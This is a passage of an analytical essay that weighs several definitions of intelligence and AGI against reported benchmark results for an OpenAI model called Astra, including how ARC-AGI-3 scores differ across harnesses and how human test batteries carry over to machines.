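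They want us to judge machines by the same kind of evidence we use for people. We infer that a colleague understands something from her conversation and the problems she solves, without looking inside her head, and no single test is decisive. They say we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models have already provided.

If they were right about the models of early 2026, Astra qualifies too. It scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, which tests doctoral-level science, and 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. It scored lower on practical work, with 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional tasks. These lower scores don't show that people would do better, because the tables compare Astra only with other models. But "almost all" cognitive tasks must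 include a lot of practical work, so high exam scores alone don't show that Astra meets the definition.

On this approach, we infer understanding from behaviour. When critics object that language models have no world model, the four researchers answer that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. This defines a world model as an ability, whereas most researchers use the term for something inside the system.

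The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the comments on Daily Nous that a big enough look-up table, such as Blockhead, could do any task that people do through a keyboard, yet no one would call it intelligent. When another reader asked whether a system very different from us could ever count as intelligent by its results alone, he said no. He added that language models prove that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the universe. Here he assumes what he needs to show, because the dispute is about whether those models are unintelligent.

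He makes a better argument about evidence. A shopper can normally tell at a glance that the fruit in a bowl is real, but a glance wouldn't be enough if she knew that many people had spent years making convincing imitations. Similarly, a good essay is strong evidence of intelligence when we know a person wrote it unaided, and weaker evidence when it comes from a machine that engineers built to produce good essays. This is a sound reason to want more than right answers from a machine. But the extra evidence could favour the machine, for example if researchers looked inside it and found general procedures like the one in the addition network.

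Another reader, Daniel Story, noticed a tension in the definition. The four researchers reject the idea that an intelligent system must have a body, calling it anthropocentric, but their definition refers to the tasks that humans can do, and some of those involve moving around.

### How efficiently a system learns

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks also think it doesn't matter that language models need far more examples than children do. They say a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is as good a player as one who took a year. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, would agree that the two play equally well, but he would call the faster learner more intelligent, other things being equal.

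In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argues that skill by itself is a poor measure, because developers can buy almost any level of skill at a single task by building in knowledge or providing more practice. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. His full formula averages over many tasks. For a single task, the idea is roughly

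efficiency = (skill gained × difficulty of generalizing) / (prior knowledge + experience)

where the difficulty depends on how far the task differs from what the system has practised. Suppose that two systems both master a new game, so that the skill gained is 1 for each, and that the difficulty is 0.6. Both begin with prior knowledge of 0.1, but the first needs experience of 0.2 and the second needs 0.5. The first system's efficiency is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2, and the second's is 0.6 / 0.6 = 1. These numbers are invented. Chollet defines the quantities by the lengths of computer programs, so, as with universal intelligence, nobody can calculate them exactly.

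He designed the ARC tasks to get around this by keeping the prior knowledge small and the same for everyone. In the original version, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule linking the grids in each pair, and applies it to a new grid. For example, hollow shapes on the left might be filled with yellow on the right. Each task has a different rule, but the rules rely only on basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every one. Models now score about as well, and OpenAI reports 98.5% for Astra.

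ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games that have no instructions. Players must discover what the controls do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people can solve all of them. It also counted how many actions they needed, because each action gives the player more experience of the game. A model must therefore finish the levels in few actions to score highly.

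### From 0.5% to 99.9%

The best model scored 0.50% when the games came out. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives lower scores for two later models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. In September, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can remember.

On ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can go on using earlier work. ARC Prize tested Astra on both at six levels of reasoning effort:

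| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With OpenAI's memory features, extra reasoning made almost no difference. This suggests that many of Astra's failures on the Standard harness came from losing track of what it had already worked out, rather than being unable to work it out.

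OpenAI had argued for its own harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's. OpenAI says the two settings match real use better and do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score and uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison, 62.7% with 7.8%, still shows a very large improvement.

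The model forms a different system with each harness, like a graduate with and without pencil and paper. The 99.9% figure is more useful for judging what OpenAI's product can learn, and the 62.7% figure for comparing models under equal conditions.

On the Provider Adapter harness, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in efficiency for longer. By this measure, Astra learned the games more efficiently than a typical person. But Chollet's measure divides by more than actions in the game, and Astra began with far more training than anyone could get through in a lifetime. Choosing games that need only basic ideas reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it, and a model that had practised on thousands of similar games would look more efficient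 than it was. OpenAI's assurance covers the harness settings but not the training material.

OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people learn to do. On Chollet's definition, then, Astra is highly intelligent over a narrow range of tasks, and it is unknown how efficiently it would learn a trade or learn to raise a child.

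A newer model may have done better. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. The next day, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, put its score at 100% and said that ARC Prize had confirmed it. The report does not name the harness, so the gain could be a tenth of a percentage point, if it was the Provider Adapter harness, or more than 37 points, if it was the Standard harness.

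### Did Astra understand the games?

Chollet's definition doesn't mention understanding, but an unfamiliar game is hard to finish in few actions without grasping how it works. Astra's notes partly show what it grasped. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan for moving two coloured mechanisms. In another it recorded the turn, its position, which way it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. ARC Prize describes such notes as compact symbolic world models.

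Astra went further on a third harness, which let it write and run programs. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find its way. It then wrote others to handle fights and moving patrols, and one that compared its predictions with what happened.

On an ability-based account, this is good evidence that Astra understood the games, because it predicted how they would behave and won. It is also fairly good evidence on a model-based account. On the Standard harness, Astra depends on its notes while it plays, so when it uses a rule it learned much earlier, it probably got that rule from the notes. Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59, by contrast, came after it had finished and was a poor guide to its method. Researchers could check whether Astra relies on its notes in this way by changing one rule in them and seeing whether its moves changed to match, as others did with the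 Othello model's record of the board.

ARC Prize noticed that leading models tend either to fail a game or play it about as efficiently as people. Once a model "understands" the mechanics (the quotation marks are ARC Prize's), it makes few wasted moves. Understanding of one small game may therefore look all-or-nothing from outside, even if a system's understanding of games in general comes in degrees. Results can also improve suddenly while a network changes gradually inside, as happened in the addition network.

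### Goals that are new

Gignac and Szodorai define human intelligence by the capacity to achieve novel goals, and artificial intelligence as an artificial system's maximal capacity to achieve novel goals through computation. In 2024 they concluded that the evidence for artificial achievement or expertise was stronger than the evidence for artificial intelligence. Their paper predates Astra, but under their definition, success at goals that Astra's training did not prepare it for would be evidence of intelligence.

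ARC-AGI-3 and OpenAI's security tests both provide some evidence of this kind. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known software weaknesses into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that models might have seen these weaknesses during training, so it built another test from weaknesses found between June and August 2026. Astra's score fell to 39.0% on the new test, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new test may be harder, but familiarity with the older weaknesses would produce the same pattern. If familiarity explains the drop, Sol's first score mostly measured achievement, while Astra could still do a good part of the work on unfamiliar material.

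OpenAI also reports a new result about prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this bound to 240, and Astra helped to reduce it to 186. Astra could not have memorized the proof, because nobody had found it before. But OpenAI says only that Astra "helped", and if mathematicians chose the method, the system that achieved the goal was Astra and the mathematicians together.

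By this definition Astra has some intelligence, and the case for it is stronger than it was for the 2024 models. Gignac and Szodorai are interested in maximal capacity, so they have reason to prefer the harness on which Astra did best. Their definition does not require understanding. A program that reached a new goal by trying billions of combinations would count as intelligent, even if it understood nothing about why one of them worked.

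They describe artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the variance that many systems' scores share, which is the artificial counterpart of g. On this definition, neither Astra nor any other single system can be AGI, just as one schoolboy cannot be a general factor.

### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

The computer scientist Pei Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), defines intelligence as an information-processing system's capacity to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. The system must work with limited computing power, respond in time to tasks that may arrive at any moment, and accept tasks it wasn't prepared for. A program that sorts lists perfectly by a fixed procedure has no intelligence on this definition, because it never adapts. AIXI, the agent with the highest possible universal intelligence, doesn't qualify either, because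 it needs unlimited computing power.

To apply this definition, we would have to watch a system for a long time while its surroundings changed and see whether it revised its beliefs and priorities, and there is no standard score for this. ARC-AGI-3 covers part of what Wang has in mind, since Astra begins each game without knowing the rules and, on the Standard harness, has to decide which of its discoveries are worth writing down. But there are no deadlines, because the games don't advance until the player acts. Resources were not very scarce either. ARC Prize spent about $26,000 on its best run on that harness, whereas it paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted, not counting bonuses.

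Astra's adaptation also takes place mostly outside the network. A language model's weights normally stay the same while people use it, and what Astra learns during a game is in its notes and working text. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, Astra can keep notes over a long project and search its earlier work. Astra therefore adapts a good deal over days of work if the notes count as part of the system, but the network alone has stopped learning. Wang wants learning to continue for as long as the system runs, so he would probably find Astra's adaptation real but limited.

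His theory has a natural place for understanding, because it holds that what a concept means to a system depends on how it relates to the system's other concepts in its experience. When Astra writes "8" for a mechanism of that colour, the symbol means whatever Astra has learned about how the mechanism moves and what it affects, and the meaning changes as Astra learns more. Searle would answer that these are only relations between symbols, but Astra also presses the controls and sees what the mechanism does.

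### A battery of human tests

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as wide-ranging and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, they use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which most designers of modern intelligence tests rely on. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes the theory as a hierarchy with g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad areas, give each a tenth of the marks and call 100% AGI. They published scores for two models:

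| Area (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving knowledge | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

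Neither model was AGI on this definition. Hendrycks and colleagues did not score Astra, and its results on other benchmarks cannot replace that score, because the battery tests things that those benchmarks leave out. For example, the tester asks the model about the main conflict in a film they showed it the previous weekend. The tester also asks for Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, and the model should point out that there was no such campaign.

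Anyone who tested Astra would have to decide whether its searchable notes count as long-term memory. A person would not get credit in a memory test for looking up last weekend's film in a diary. Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure underlying abilities, not ways of compensating for their absence, which is a reason to exclude the notes. But a system that can always search its notes may not need the ability to remember without them.

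The battery tests some understanding. Reading comprehension is worth three of the 100 marks, and GPT-5 received all three. In one science question, the test-taker must find the net force on a two-kilogram object moving at a constant three metres per second. The answer is zero, but a physics student who believed in impetus would probably say some force must be keeping the object going. As with the Force Concept Inventory, though, one right answer does not show that the reasoning behind it was right.

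Human norms do not automatically carry over to machines. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that decades of research on people cannot show whether an adapted question measures the same ability in a machine. For example, putting a short list of nonsense words into alphabetical order tests a person's working memory because the person must hold the words in mind. A language model can refer to the list in its input at every step.

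The equal weights are also a choice. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) suggests illustrative weights, including 14% for reasoning, 13% for knowledge and 6% for speed, based partly on how strongly each area relates to g in people. The full set raises GPT-5's total from 57% to 64% and GPT-4's from 27% to 30%.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* instead changes how the ten scores are combined, so that a high score in one area compensates less for a low score in another. It raises each score to a power *p*, takes the average, and then reverses the power. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. When *p* is 0.5, GPT-5 gets 49%. As *p* approaches zero, so does GPT-5's total, because it scored zero on storing long-term memories. The same ten results can therefore give 64%, 57%, 49% or close to 0%.

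A system with full marks in every area would score 100% by any of these methods, so the weights affect how far from AGI a model seems to be, but not whether it has reached AGI. None of the totals measures g, because each describes a single system.

### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that any such total would be an invention. Like Legg and Hutter, they connect general intelligence with achieving a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. But there are countless possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to sort and weight them. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally plausible model could give a very different figure.

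They think using people as the standard does not help, because people are also good at only some things. We learn languages easily but reason badly about abstract propositions, and almost all our plans would fail at the bottom of the sea. They call typical human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange", with superhuman ability at some tasks, poor performance at others, and occasional errors that almost no one would make.

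A bizarre mistake therefore does not show that a system lacks general intelligence. Changes to an image that are too small for people to see can make an image classifier mistake one object for another, and critics have concluded that these programs never learned the concepts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the classifiers respond consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. People have blind spots too, and nobody decides that a person is unintelligent because an optical illusion fools her.

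The argument works for general intelligence but less well for understanding. A classifier that calls a strawberry a poodle may be useful in thousands of other cases, but if it often gets strawberries wrong, we should doubt that it understands what they are. Failures also matter more when they affect a large class of goals. TecStudio reports complaints from users that GPT-6.2 Astra stops during long tasks to ask odd questions and repeats steps in loops. If those complaints are typical, the problem is more than a blind spot, because much human work consists of long tasks.

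The other consequence is that a high IQ score does not show that a machine is generally intelligent. Language models can already score above the human average on IQ tests. In people, solving such puzzles may go with a wider set of abilities, but that link has to be shown separately for machines. The same caution applies to ARC-AGI-3, which is one reason ARC Prize did not treat a score of 99.9% as proof of AGI.

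### A reply for the single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a single scale loses a huge amount of information, but only "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak". Among language models the correlations are strong, and a single factor has accounted for between 66% and 90% of the differences in benchmark scores.

When test scores correlate strongly, the choice of tests and weights matters much less. Suppose that each pair of ten benchmarks correlates at 0.7, and that one laboratory ranks models by their average on the first five while another uses the last five. The two averages will correlate at 0.92, even though they share no benchmarks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's rival model of intelligence, with its very different figures, would be hard to build from such benchmarks.

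Some comparisons don't depend on how the areas are weighted. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' areas, so it is the more capable of the two on this battery whatever the weights, though we can't say by how much without choosing them.

The reply is limited because a factor reflects only abilities that vary among the systems tested. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories, so that ability would add nothing to a factor extracted from models like them, however much it matters to people. The correlations are also between scores of language models, so they give no basis for ranking a model against a person or a crow, whose strengths follow a different pattern.

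Even among language models, a single scale distinguishes old models from new ones better than it ranks the leading ones. In OpenAI's own tables, Astra beats Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 97.6% to 87.8% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but loses by 57.2% to 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. Which of the two is more intelligent depends on how much weight each test gets, as it did for Ana and Ben.
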